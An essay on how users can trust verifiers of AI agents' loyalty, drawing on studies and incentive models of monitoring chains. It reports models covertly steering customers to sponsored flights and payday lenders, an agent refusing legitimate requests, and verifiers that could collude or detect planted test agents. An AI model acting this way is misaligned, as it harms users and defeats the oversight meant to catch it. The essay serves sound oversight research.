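# Ending the regress of trust in verifiers of AI agents

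## Why checking an AI agent leads to a chain of checkers

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a large language model, that takes a goal from a person, the user, and then chooses and carries out the steps itself, such as searching, comparing options, filling in forms and paying. The company that builds or runs the agent, the supplier, may earn more if the agent's choices lean a certain way. A user who cannot tell whether the choices are skewed this way can ask someone else to check, but the checker will often be another AI system or an organisation that relies on one. The user cannot judge the checker's work either, and adding a second checker to check the first raises the same problem. This series, in which each checker needs another before anyone can rely on it, is the regress of trust.

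The running example is an invented user, Mara, who lets an agent choose her loans, insurance and larger purchases. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent favours its supplier, in which case she loses $1,000 a year through more expensive credit and worse insurance. Her expected loss is $100 a year. Suppose she can also consult a verifier, meaning any person, organisation or AI system that tells the user whether an agent is loyal. This verifier misses 30% of disloyal agents and never flags a loyal one.

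Among 1,000 people in Mara's position, 100 have disloyal agents. The verifier catches 70 of these and passes the other 30, along with all 900 loyal agents. So 30 of the 930 agents that pass, or about 3.2%, are disloyal, and the expected loss from keeping an agent that passed is about $32 a year. That is a large improvement, but it depends entirely on the verifier's 30% miss rate being correct.

### What Mara can see for herself

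Suppliers have a motive to steer. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, give the example of Amazon's shopping agent, which recommends and buys products on the strength of a customer's purchase history. Customers do not learn how it weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives, or whether advertising relationships play a part. (The brief argues for a legal duty of loyalty, one of the things a public institution might enforce.)

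Language models also readily follow such a motive when given one. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as booking assistants, with company instructions that encouraged but did not order them to favour certain airlines. Each model had to recommend one of two flights, and 18 of the 23 recommended the sponsored one more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much. In another test, a customer in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and every model but one suggested a sponsored payday lender in at least 60% of trials. Because the experimenters supplied the motive in the prompt, these rates measure how easily a supplier could steer a model, not how many suppliers do so.

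Mara probably would not catch this even if she checked every sentence of the agent's reply. Wu and colleagues detected no false statement about cost, duration or stopovers in any reply, but when the models brought up a sponsored flight that the customer had not asked for, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe an even clearer case. A user wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys at $450 because its company has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within budget and may never learn that the cheaper offer existed.

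The capability gap is the difference between what an agent or verifier can do and what the user can judge. Mara knows what coffee costs and would notice if her agent overpaid, but she does not know whether a forty-page home insurance policy is the best of the sixty on the market. An agent that serves her faithfully on coffee but favours its supplier on insurance would leave the same record as a loyal agent everywhere she can check. Because that record is equally likely whether her agent is loyal or disloyal, the chance that it is disloyal is still 10% after ten years of well-bought coffee.

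Comparing answers with a neighbour is a limited check, because the steering can depend on who is asking. In the flight test, the models recommended the sponsored option 64.1% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 48.6% to those who seemed poor.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight test on twelve models, but added a request to the customer's message. It asked the model to set out all the flights in a neutral table before choosing the cheapest one that would do. The rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open-weight models, and to zero on two OpenAI models. Anyone who uses a shopping agent should probably make the same request. But the customer's message in that test already contained the full list of flights, and price determined which was better. Mara's agent compiles the list of insurers itself, so a neutral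 table would not help her if it contained the wrong policies, and picking the cheapest policy is a poor way to choose insurance.

We know less about how much steering costs people than about whether it works. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 participants choose an eBook from a catalogue in which a fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored. Participants chose sponsored books much more often when a conversational agent promoted them than when they were placed in ordinary search results. However, *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that the experiments showed no significant drop in how participants valued their book when they could take a dollar instead. A sponsored eBook may be nearly as good as any other. That is less likely with loans, but Mara's $1,000 is still an assumption.

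### Disloyalty, incompetence, and two ways for a verifier to fail

Loyalty here means acting for the user's interests when they differ from the supplier's or anyone else's. It is separate from competence. Riedl and Desai call a failure of competence the "errant tool problem", and one of their examples is a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. They reserve the term "agentic loyalty problem" for an agent that serves the company deploying it.

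If Mara overpays for insurance once, she cannot tell whether her agent is clumsy or disloyal. A clumsy agent overpays all sorts of sellers, while a disloyal one overpays its supplier's partners. To detect this pattern, someone has to know which choice was better and watch the agent face the same choice many times with only the sponsor changed. Wu and colleagues did this by picking the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so that a model's preference for a particular airline could not be mistaken for favoring sponsors. Mara cannot run this experiment because she buys each policy only once.

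She also can't wait for better models to solve the problem. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes like the $31 eggs, but Wu and colleagues found that larger models didn't always treat the customer better than smaller ones in the same family. The larger models treated the customer much better in the Claude and Gemini families, but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

Consumer Reports' *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents*, an account of a Stanford workshop held in April 2025, illustrates the need for a verifier with the example of Bob, who needs a dishwasher. A loyal agent compares machines on Bob's criteria, while a disloyal one favours whichever manufacturer pays its provider the highest commission. Bob still gets a dishwasher from the disloyal agent, but it is worse or more expensive. The workshop's participants proposed independent "agent audits" and simulated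 test environments, so that someone with the means to test the agent could do so on Bob's behalf.

A verifier can fail Mara through error or capture. It errs when it tries to find disloyal agents but misses some. It is captured when it comes to serve those it checks, or some other interest, instead of the user. The two look the same to Mara because in both cases the verifier certifies a disloyal agent as loyal, but they need different remedies.

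If the verifier misses 30% of disloyal agents through random errors that are independent between runs, Mara can ask for a second run. Only 9 of the 100 disloyal agents would pass twice, and about 1% of agents with two passes would be disloyal. If the misses come from a blind spot, the same 30 agents pass again, and she needs a better test. Neither step helps if the verifier is captured. It passes all 100 disloyal agents on every run, so her risk stays at 10%, and a better test only makes the certificate more impressive. Reducing that risk requires changing who pays the verifier, who chooses it, or what it stands to lose.

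### A verifier at work

In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) built roughly the kind of verifier the workshop had asked for. Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative commissioned the work, and Greenwood published the code and test data. The method starts from a written contract that lists the agent's duties to its user and from a file of permissions, such as spending limits and approved sellers. The agent under test receives these duties as instructions and then answers 47 requests, 40 from consumers and 7 from businesses.

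Seven fixed scorers, ordinary programs that apply a rule, check each answer for particular behaviour. A language model then judges the whole answer by comparing it with a description of what a loyal agent should have done, and gives it a score between 0 and 1. In the April 2026 run, the agent was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the judge was gpt-4o, a larger OpenAI model. Greenwood's headline results cover five of the fixed scorers and the judge.

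| Check | Scenarios where it applied | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Offered a chance to confirm or correct a transaction | 47 | 47 |
| Kept sellers' payments from influencing a recommendation | 3 | 3 |
| Respected websites' machine-readable terms | 4 | 4 |
| Put a legal requirement ahead of company policy | 3 | 3 |
| Negotiated properly with an agent who also owed duties | 1 | 1 |
| Final judge, consumer requests | 40 | 33 |
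| Final judge, business requests | 7 | 7 |

All seven failures were refusals of legitimate requests. When a user asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, the agent replied that it was not authorised to give market valuations. When asked to recommend a restaurant, it said it could deal only with approved vendors. The agent was either incompetent or too cautious in these cases, but it never put anyone else's interests ahead of the user's.

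Only the three remaining scenarios had an actual conflict of interest, and they are weak evidence. An agent that let commissions sway it half the time would still pass three such tests in a row one time in eight. One of the three passes was also generous. The user asked for a good 65-inch television, and the expected answer included disclosing any affiliate sellers. The agent recommended three televisions with no explicit disclosure, but the fixed scorer passed it, and so did the judge, with a score of 0.50.

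Greenwood says the results are evidence about specific behaviours and do not certify loyalty. The only agent tested had been instructed to be loyal, so the results also cannot be used to estimate what Mara most needs to know, the share of disloyal agents that would pass the tests. Such instructions do not always work. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to consider only the customer's interests, it generally made sponsored recommendations more often.

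The verifier had also made mistakes. In a December 2025 run, one scenario was about choosing project management software, and the right answer was to disclose a referral commission. The scorer for conflicts of interest found no payment data in the scenario's file, recorded "No compensation detected", and passed the agent. Greenwood later found that several scorers were passing cases by default when they should not have, and rewrote them to record "not applicable". This was a simple error that benefited nobody, and a code change fixed it once a person had read through the output.

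### Who checks the judge?

The headline figure of 33 out of 40 comes from the judge, which, unlike the fixed scorers, does not follow rules that a programmer can read. Greenwood acknowledges that the judge's "variance across seeds is unmeasured", meaning that nobody has run it repeatedly on the same answers, with different random starting points, to see how often its scores change. However, a second run of the whole evaluation gave nearly the same average score.

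A steady average is weak reassurance, though, because individual verdicts can still change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare the same 500 pairs of answers several times under identical conditions. The overall score moved by only about one point because changes in opposite directions cancelled out, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed, most of them close calls. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four other judges ten times each and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending mainly on the judge. Both studies measured judgments of answer quality, so neither figure carries over to a loyalty test, but they show that the rate of changed verdicts has to be measured for each judge. When only three scenarios bear on conflicts of interest, averaging also does very little to smooth out such changes.

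Measuring the variance would take little work, but it would not show whether the judge is right, because a judge can repeat the same mistake every time. Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies from the flight test to three judges. gpt-4o classified 47% of the replies as recommending the sponsored flight, gpt-oss-120b 65%, and gpt-4o-mini 71%. These results cannot all be right, and choosing among them requires another verifier, someone who reads the replies and knows the answer.

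A judge's set-up matters as much as the choice of judge. In their first attempt, Maier and colleagues gave one judge too little room to finish its reasoning. It returned blanks, which the software recorded as "unclear", so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% when it should have been near 65%. They caught the fault because the rate did not match figures that Wu and colleagues had already published. So they checked their verifier against an earlier one, which had itself used gpt-4o as a judge.

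Capture of a judge is harder to rule out from results than error is. In *Loyal Agent Evals* the agent and the judge come from the same company. Nothing suggests that this affected the scores, but if Mara's agent ran on an OpenAI model, the final judgment of its loyalty would come from her supplier's own product. A judge also takes its instructions through a prompt, as a booking assistant does. Maier and colleagues found that gpt-4o, acting as the assistant, recommended the sponsored flight in 45 of 100 trials after a nudge in its prompt. Whoever writes the judge's prompt may be able to influence its verdicts in a similar way.

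For now, a person can end the chain by reading the work herself, because the tasks are easy. Anyone can see that a refusal to recommend a restaurant is silly, and a patient reader could work out which of Maier's three judges counted correctly. But once the agent is comparing sixty insurance policies on terms that Mara cannot follow, she cannot check the agent's work or the judge's. The same capability gap keeps her from checking whoever audits the judge.

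### Where the chain might stop

An end point is whatever the user relies on without a further verifier behind it. Whether a chain of verifiers could do without one, by running on for ever or by closing into a circle, is a question of logic that needs its own argument. If it cannot, there are several candidates:

- A public institution, such as a regulator or a court, could stand behind the verifiers and answer for them.
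- Many independent verifiers could examine the same agent, so that Mara relies on their agreement and on no single one of them.
- A mathematical proof could establish that the agent has some property, and a program small enough for people to inspect could check the proof.
- Rival auditors could earn rewards for exposing each other's mistakes, with a referee to decide their disputes.
- Mara could accept some trust that she has no means of verifying.

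## Whether a chain or a circle of verifiers can hold without trust

Mara's problem has the form of an argument in five steps:

1. Mara may rely on an agent or a verifier only if something else that she may rely on vouches for it.
2. Only something more capable than Mara can judge the agent.
3. Mara cannot judge the loyalty of anything more capable than she is.
4. So every verifier that vouches for the agent needs another verifier to vouch for it.
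5. Neither an endless series of verifiers nor a circular one gives Mara grounds to rely on any of them.

If all five claims are true, Mara has no grounds for relying on an agent whose work she cannot judge, however many certificates it has. Anyone who thinks she does have grounds must reject at least one of the claims. The claims do allow her to rely on an agent to buy coffee, because she can judge that work herself and her own judgement counts as something that can vouch for the agent.

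| Way out | Claim it rejects | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Trust accepted without verification | Reliance always needs something to vouch | Some reliance may be reasonable with nothing behind it |
| Proofs, and contests between auditors | Only something more capable than Mara can judge the agent | Checking a proof or settling a dispute can be much easier than the work under dispute |
| Public institutions | Mara cannot judge the loyalty of anything more capable than she is | She can judge a court by its record, its rules and what its officials stand to lose |
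| Many independent verifiers | Every verifier needs another verifier behind it | Verifiers that agree can support each other |
| A circle of verifiers | A circular series gives no grounds | Each verifier may behave well because another is watching |

The fourth claim follows from the first three only if Mara considers verifiers one at a time. She may have no reason to trust any one of ten strangers, yet have good reason to believe them when all ten describe the same car without having spoken to each other. Proofs are also limited, because no program can decide every question about how other programs behave.

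The fifth claim goes back to the Greek sceptics, who argued that anyone who defends a belief must give a reason, then a reason for that reason, and so on. The reasons either go on for ever, come round in a circle, or stop at a bare assumption. Sextus Empiricus, who recorded the argument around 200 AD, concluded that we should suspend judgement.

The sceptics were right that a circle of verifiers cannot establish trust if the verifiers only issue statements about each other. Suppose verifier A certifies B, B certifies C, and C certifies A. Three captured verifiers working together would issue the same certificates as three loyal ones, so Mara could not tell from the certificates whether the verifiers were loyal.

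But a verifier, unlike a reason, may behave better because it might be checked. A dishonest guard may work honestly because someone might check his work and dock his pay. So a chain or a circle of verifiers might give Mara grounds to rely on it even if no member is honest by nature, provided that each expects to lose by cheating. Economists have worked out when that expectation is reasonable.

### Hurwicz's guardians

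Hurwicz (2007) opened his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, with two ancient opinions. The Roman satirist Juvenal thought it useless to set guards over wives because nobody could trust the guards. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz agreed with neither. He accepted that we run out of guardians if every guardian needs another, but he observed that people enforce many rules reasonably well and offered several explanations for this.

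Some enforcement needs no guardian, such as a car park device that slashes the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit. Hurwicz thought that some guardians, though rare, have both the power to stop corruption and ethical standards that rule it out. He called them "intervenors". Voters can also act as guardians at the top. If the police are corrupt and their elected supervisors tolerate it, voters can vote the supervisors out.

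Self-interest can also motivate enforcement. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. Higher judicial officials eventually set up a sting operation and prosecuted them. The officials were ambitious, and the arrests helped their careers.

These examples are encouraging, but in each one somebody could recognise the offence. Judicial officials can identify a bribe, and voters can learn from a trial that their police took money. Mara and her fellow users could vote out a regulator who let agents sell them bad insurance, but they would first have to find out that it was bad.

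Hurwicz also proposed a circle in which guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. He said the circle works if watching someone is enough to make them behave truthfully. That is a large assumption, because the guards could split the treasure, and all three would then have a reason to keep quiet. Strulovici (2020) points out in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* that Hurwicz did not analyse the circle formally and left out corruption between the guards.

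### Why bribery can unravel a chain

Strulovici (2021) proved in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* that a chain of verifiers can fail completely, though it looks safer than a circle because nobody in it watches the person who watches them.

The model starts with a suspect who may or may not have committed a crime. The first monitor can pay c to investigate. If the suspect is guilty, an investigation finds the evidence with probability λ. The monitor then either accuses the suspect or reports finding nothing, and he can invent an accusation. If he accuses the suspect, a second monitor can investigate whether he had any evidence, at the same cost and with the same chance of success, and can accuse him of inventing the charge. A third monitor checks the second, and so on. The chain ends when a monitor reports finding nothing. Every accuser receives a reward, and everyone accused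 pays a fine. The monitors care only about money.

If bribery were impossible and an investigation cost $1,000 and succeeded 80% of the time, a fixed reward of about $6,560 and a fixed fine of about $15,600 could sustain the chain. Each monitor would investigate honestly half the time, make a blind accusation 2% of the time, and otherwise report nothing. With those frequencies, all three options would earn the same on average, so no monitor would gain by changing his behavior. One accusation in five would be false, but the investigations would still be informative.

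If bribes are possible, the second monitor will hide proof that the first one lied. Reporting it is worth about $6,250 to him, after accounting for the small risk that the third monitor falsely accuses him, but it would cost the first monitor $15,600. A bribe of $10,000 therefore leaves both of them better off.

To prevent this, the reward for exposing someone must be at least as large as the damage the exposure does to the two of them together. If Rₙ is monitor n's reward, Pₙ the fine he would pay if accused, and αₙ₊₁ the chance that the next monitor wrongly accuses him, the condition is

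Rₙ ≥ Pₙ₋₁ + αₙ₊₁Pₙ.

In the example, the reward has to rise from $6,560 to at least $15,600. But at that price blind accusations become profitable. A monitor who accuses without looking collects the reward for certain and pays a fine only if the next monitor accuses him in turn. To make him think twice, the fine must satisfy

Rₙ ≤ (λβₙ₊₁ + δₙ₊₁)Pₙ,

where βₙ₊₁ is the chance that the next monitor investigates honestly and δₙ₊₁ the chance that he accuses regardless of what he finds. The bracket is less than 1 because investigations sometimes fail, so the fine must be larger than the reward. The next monitor's reward must then match this larger fine, or he will take a bribe. With the frequencies above the bracket is 0.42, so the fine rises to about $37,200, the next reward must be at least that, and the next fine is about $88,600.

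Monitors could slow this growth by behaving differently, but they cannot stop it. An honest investigation costs $1,000 and, unlike a blind accusation, protects the monitor from being caught by the next one. If the next monitor hardly ever investigates, that protection is not worth $1,000. Strulovici shows that the next monitor's probability of investigating honestly, βₙ₊₁, must be at least c/Pₙ, the cost of an investigation divided by the current monitor's fine. If nobody can pay a reward above $10,000, the bribery condition also keeps fines below $10,000, so each monitor must investigate honestly at least a tenth of the time.

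Rewards grow most slowly when the next monitor investigates exactly a tenth of the time and accuses blindly otherwise. A false accuser then escapes only if the next monitor investigates and finds nothing, which happens 10% × 20% = 2% of the time. So each reward must be at least 1/0.98 times the one before, an increase of about 2%. With M as the largest possible reward, the general rule is

Rₙ₊₁ ≥ Rₙ / (1 − (1 − λ)c/M).

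No one investigates for a reward smaller than the cost of investigating, so rewards start at $1,000 or more. If they grow by 2% a round, they pass $10,000 within 114 rounds, and sooner if they grow faster.

Somewhere along the chain, then, a monitor has no reason to investigate honestly. His verdict will not depend on the facts, so the monitor before him gains nothing by getting the facts right. The same reasoning applies to every earlier monitor, so nobody in the chain investigates honestly. A larger budget moves the point where the incentive first fails further along the chain, but the result is the same for any finite budget.

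No real case would produce 114 accusations in a row, but the chain can fail just because the monitors foresee what would happen if one did. Most people don't plan that far ahead, so a human chain might work well enough. I would be reluctant to rely on AI verifiers being equally short-sighted, since they may plan much better than people.

### What changes when the assumptions change

Only perfect detection removes the limit. Raising the success rate of detection to 99%, or cutting the cost of an investigation to a hundredth of the largest reward, postpones the limit to about round 2,300.

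In the basic model, the chain ends when a monitor reports finding nothing, so nobody checks that monitor. This matters more to Mara, whose main fear is a verifier that passes a disloyal agent. Strulovici sketches an extension in which the next monitor also investigates silent monitors and may catch them shirking or hiding evidence. Punishments must still grow without limit if the detection rates for false accusations and improper silence add up to less than 1. If each rate is 80%, they add up to 1.6 and the proof no longer applies, because a monitor who takes a bribe runs a serious risk that the next one will expose him.

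That suggests that verifiers who pass agents need checking as much as those who fail them, and that the checkers must catch at least half of the misconduct on average, though it does not prove that such a chain works. If more capable agents and verifiers hide their faults better, detection could fall below half and the impossibility would return.

The theorem also assumes that neighbours always find a bribe that suits them both. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2017) studied how an employer might spoil these deals by randomising a monitor's reward and letting only the monitor know it. Suppose exposure would cost a suspect $7,000, and the monitor's secret reward for reporting him is equally likely to be nothing or $6,000. A bribe of $6,000 always works but saves the suspect only $1,000. A token bribe works half the time and saves nearly $7,000 when it does, or about $3,500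 on average. The suspect therefore offers the token bribe, and half the time the monitor reports him. If the suspect had known the reward, he would have bribed the monitor successfully every time. Ortner and Chassang found that whether random rewards are best depends on what the parties already know about each other. Their model has only one monitor, so it doesn't show how well the method would work along a chain.

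A chain can fail without any bribery if checking uses up the evidence. Strulovici gives the example of a doping test with two blood samples. Once the first laboratory has tested its sample, the second laboratory holds the only one left and can report whatever it likes, since nothing remains to contradict it. The first laboratory knows this, so it has no reason to be honest either. The same collapse occurs with any fixed number of single-use samples, even a thousand, because somebody would eventually hold the last one. (A last laboratory that everyone knew to be honest would rescue the chain, which is one argument that some verifiers must care about the truth for its own sake.)

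Evidence that anyone can reproduce avoids this problem. Physicists can measure the electron's mass as often as they like, so there is no last measurement, and a paymaster can reward each investigator whose report agrees with the conclusion that later evidence supports. If each test is right 80% of the time and two answers start out equally likely, an answer with three more results in its favor than the other has a 98.5% probability of being correct.

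Tests of AI agents can produce this kind of evidence, because a tester can run the same version on the same task as often as needed. But nobody can recreate the insurance market as it stood when Mara's agent bought her policy. Even with unlimited evidence, somebody has to pay the rewards faithfully, and Mara would need a reason to rely on whoever does.

### Testing the monitor in secret

An employer who wants the truth doesn't need a second monitor to check the first. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposed a contract that holds a monitor accountable for his own monitoring, even when his observations are private and take effort to make. An earlier draft, Rahman (2009), gives the example of a restaurant where Ann hires Bob to count the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills. Sometimes she secretly takes money out. On those nights she pays Bob only if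 he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. If Bob skips the count, he doesn't know which report will get him paid.

The payments have to reflect how rare the tests are. Suppose Bob values the effort of counting the till at $5, and Ann takes money on 1% of nights. With a flat wage, Bob could report a match every night without counting and be right 99% of the time. Ann can instead pay him $5.10 for correctly reporting a match and $510 for correctly reporting a mismatch. Bob then earns an average of $5.05 a night by always reporting a match, $5.10 by always reporting a mismatch, and $5.15, after subtracting his effort, by counting. Rarer tests require a larger payment for catching a mismatch, but the average amount Ann pays stays about the same.

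Rahman argues that this stops the regress. If a monitor's shortcut changes the pattern of his reports, the right payments can discourage it. If it never changes the pattern, the shortcut detects other people's misconduct just as well as the official procedure, so nobody needs to prevent it.

Someone could test AI verifiers in the same way, by planting deliberately disloyal agents among the real ones and paying the verifier for each planted agent it catches. The difficulty is finding a tester who, like Ann, both wants an honest result and is able to run the test. Ann wants an honest count because the money in the till is hers, and she can take some out herself. Mara would bear the loss from a disloyal agent but could not build a convincing one to plant, and her supplier, who could, may prefer a lenient verifier. A very capable verifier might also learn to recognise the planted agents and work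 hard only on those.

Rahman calls vulnerability to collusion a "notable weakness" of these contracts. In another example from the draft, a principal secretly tells Friday either to work or to shirk, and pays Robinson for correctly reporting whether Friday worked. If Friday tells Robinson his instructions, Robinson can collect the money without watching him. Rahman fixes this by paying Friday whenever Robinson reports that Friday worked, even when Friday was told to shirk. Friday then has a reason to lie about his instructions, so Robinson can't rely on what Friday tells him.

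This makes tips unreliable, but the two can still share everything they know and split the proceeds. Only they saw what happened, so they can agree on reports that match the instructions. Strulovici adds that the principal could make a corrupt deal with the person under surveillance, which in Mara's case would mean the tester warning the supplier.

### A circle of peers

Levine and Modica's *Peer discipline and incentives within groups* (2016) does without the outside paymaster. The members of a group agree on what each should do, and then each may audit the neighbour on one side. The first round of audits checks whether the neighbour kept to the agreement, and each later round checks whether the neighbour carried out their own audit in the previous round. Auditors punish neighbours who appear to have failed. After every round, the audits continue with a probability that the group fixed in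 advance.

Suppose a punishment costs a member $10,000, an audit costs the auditor $1,000, and breaking the agreement or skipping an audit raises the chance of a bad audit result from 5% to 55%. A member who could gain $3,000 by breaking the agreement will keep to it if there is a 60% chance of a first round of audits, because the extra expected punishment is 60% × 50% × $10,000 = $3,000. An auditor saves only $1,000 by skipping an audit, so a 20% chance of another round is enough to deter him. On average, each member carries out less than one audit. The possibility of another round deters misconduct without ever requiring larger punishments.

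The scheme requires that the punishment be large enough compared with the temptation, that the audits be cheap and accurate enough, and that members find it hard to renegotiate. Once everyone has acted, the audits only add costs, so the whole group would be better off cancelling them. If the members expect to cancel, nobody keeps to the agreement. In the example, the remaining audits and punishments cost each member an expected $1,125, so the circle fails if the members can hold another meeting for less than that. Levine and Modica suggest, as an extreme remedy, that everyone smash their phones at the end of the first meeting.

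AI verifiers that can exchange messages could easily hold such a meeting. Whether they would collude belongs with the case for using many verifiers. The circle also enforces whatever its members have agreed on, so the same audits could be used to punish a verifier for being too lenient with suppliers or for being too strict. Levine and Modica had in mind groups such as farm lobbies, trade unions and criminal gangs, which discipline their members for the group's own benefit.

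### How accreditation bodies check each other

Many of the test reports and certificates used in international trade rely on an existing circle of verifiers. If a laboratory reports that a toy contains no lead, a national accreditation body may have checked that the laboratory is competent. The accreditation bodies evaluate each other. Since January 2026 their world association has been Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI). SECO's *The accreditation network*, a Swiss government guide, explains that it was formed by merging the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). According to European Accreditation's *Global ACI Recognition*, it began the year with 126 accreditation bodies as full members and six recognised regional groups.

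The evaluation rules predate the merger. IAF/ILAC (2025) issued a revised edition in September 2025, which becomes compulsory after 18 months, and APAC (2026), the Asia-Pacific group, still listed the IAF/ILAC rules among its references in April 2026. The rules contain several defences against collusion:

- Evaluators should come from a cross-section of member bodies, and none may have worked for or advised the body under evaluation in the previous three years.
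- The same person should not lead two full evaluations of a body in a row.
- Evaluators must read a sample of files and watch the body's assessors at work. Each re-evaluation has to cover at least half of the body's types of accreditation in this way, and two in succession have to cover them all.

The regional groups go through a similar process. Evaluators from elsewhere examine the European group every four years, for example.

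Private deals are harder to arrange among 126 members with changing teams than among Hurwicz's three guards. But the members still have some influence over their evaluators. A trainee evaluator needs positive feedback from both senior colleagues and the body under evaluation to qualify for a team, and evaluators need the same for later promotions. A management committee makes the final decision and looks into the reasons for any negative feedback, but an ambitious evaluator still has a reason to be lenient. The body under evaluation also lists the assessments that evaluators can watch, using criteria set by the team leader.

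This can go wrong without bribery. Every member benefits if the public trusts accredited certificates, so each has a reason to correct a careless colleague, but to do it quietly. The rules keep evaluation reports confidential, with listed exceptions, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often evaluators find serious faults or how many they miss.

This circle may stay honest largely because of pressure from outside it. Global ACI's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026) recommends wording for laws and contracts that would accept certificates only from bodies accredited by a signatory to its arrangement. Regulators who adopt that wording can also withdraw it, and the members would then lose much of their business. An importer who doubts a report on lead in toys can also send the toy to a different laboratory. Mara has no such test for her insurance,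 so she would have to depend on a regulator to notice that the circle had failed.

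## Public institutions as the trusted end point

Mara already relies on public bodies for things she cannot judge. She has never inspected her bank's accounts or a restaurant's kitchen, but she trusts public officials to make sure that someone does. A public institution could do the same for AI agents by serving as an anchor, a single end point on which other verifiers depend. It might test agents itself, or license private verifiers, assign them to suppliers and punish those that lie.

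### Why an anchor is more than another verifier

Mara can't judge a regulator's technical work any better than a verifier's, but she and other users can hold a regulator to account by other means. Voters can remove the politicians in charge of it. Courts can order a supplier to hand over its contracts and emails. Journalists can publish what a former employee tells them. The law can also make suppliers and verifiers liable for the losses they cause. None of this requires knowledge of language models, just as jurors don't need to know how to design a bridge to decide whether an engineer took a bribe to approve one.

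Like voting, the other methods fail if nobody finds out that something went wrong. So a public institution can serve as an anchor only under certain conditions:

- People can learn of its failures without relying on the institution itself or on the suppliers.
- Those people can make the institution, or the officials who run it, pay for failing.
- It controls something that verifiers need, such as their licences, assignments or fees.
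- It has evidence about the verifiers that neither they nor the suppliers can doctor.

### An agency that uses its suppliers' tools

An agency could easily end up needing AI tools to understand AI agents and buying those tools from the suppliers it oversees. Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* describes a workshop where people from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI joined researchers to work on standards for loyal agents. One group planned to develop evaluations that use language models as judges. It makes sense to consult the companies that know the technology, and although Consumer Reports is a private organisation, a public agency with a small budget would probably start in much the same way.

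If a supplier had built the agency's tool to overlook the supplier's own commissions, the tool would pass all of that supplier's agents. The agency would publish a reassuring report, and voters, courts and journalists would have nothing to act on.

The agency can guard against this by planting disloyal agents of its own, much as Ann tested Bob by taking money from the till. It doesn't need to understand how the tool works. Such agents are easy to make. Wu and colleagues biased their booking assistants just by adding instructions to a prompt. If the agency planted 200 and the tool caught 140, it could tell Mara that the tool misses about 30% of such agents, give or take six percentage points.

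That figure would hold only for the kind of disloyalty the agency had planted. A supplier could train a preference into a model, which may be much harder to spot than an instruction in a prompt. It could also design the tool to catch crude cases but miss that preference. A second tool from a rival supplier, or an open-weight model run on the agency's own computers, would make this harder.

The agency can also look for evidence that has nothing to do with AI. If an insurer pays Mara's supplier a commission on each policy, there will be a contract and a series of bank transfers. An accountant with the legal power to demand records can find both.

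An agency can be less capable than the agents it oversees and still be a useful end point for trust. But it needs staff who can build their own tests, the power to demand records, and at least one tool that did not come from the supplier it is examining. Without these, suppliers would in effect be certifying themselves with the government's approval.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A field experiment in India shows how a trusted end point can discipline auditors without being better at auditing than they are. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe the experiment, which they ran for two years with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a fast-growing industrial state.

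Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid a certified private auditor. The system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports. But the regulator thought the audits so unreliable that it barely reviewed them. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, which was usually less than the cost of collecting and analysing the samples, and some auditors were evidently not collecting them.

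The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that qualified for these audits. The researchers chose 233 at random for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had several parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
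- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. This is a back-check, a second inspection of a random sample of cases that a verifier has already judged. The colleges never audited plants of this kind themselves, so they had no customers among them to please.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

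To measure how much auditors lied under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the unreformed plants. For particulates, the main ingredient of visible smoke, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59%. The auditors also seem to have chosen their numbers to avoid attention, since 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

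Across all pollutants, back-checks found 56% of readings within the limits at unreformed plants, while auditors reported a figure 29 percentage points higher. The reform cut that gap by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported compliance 18 points less often at the reformed plants, so the reform didn't work by attracting more honest people.

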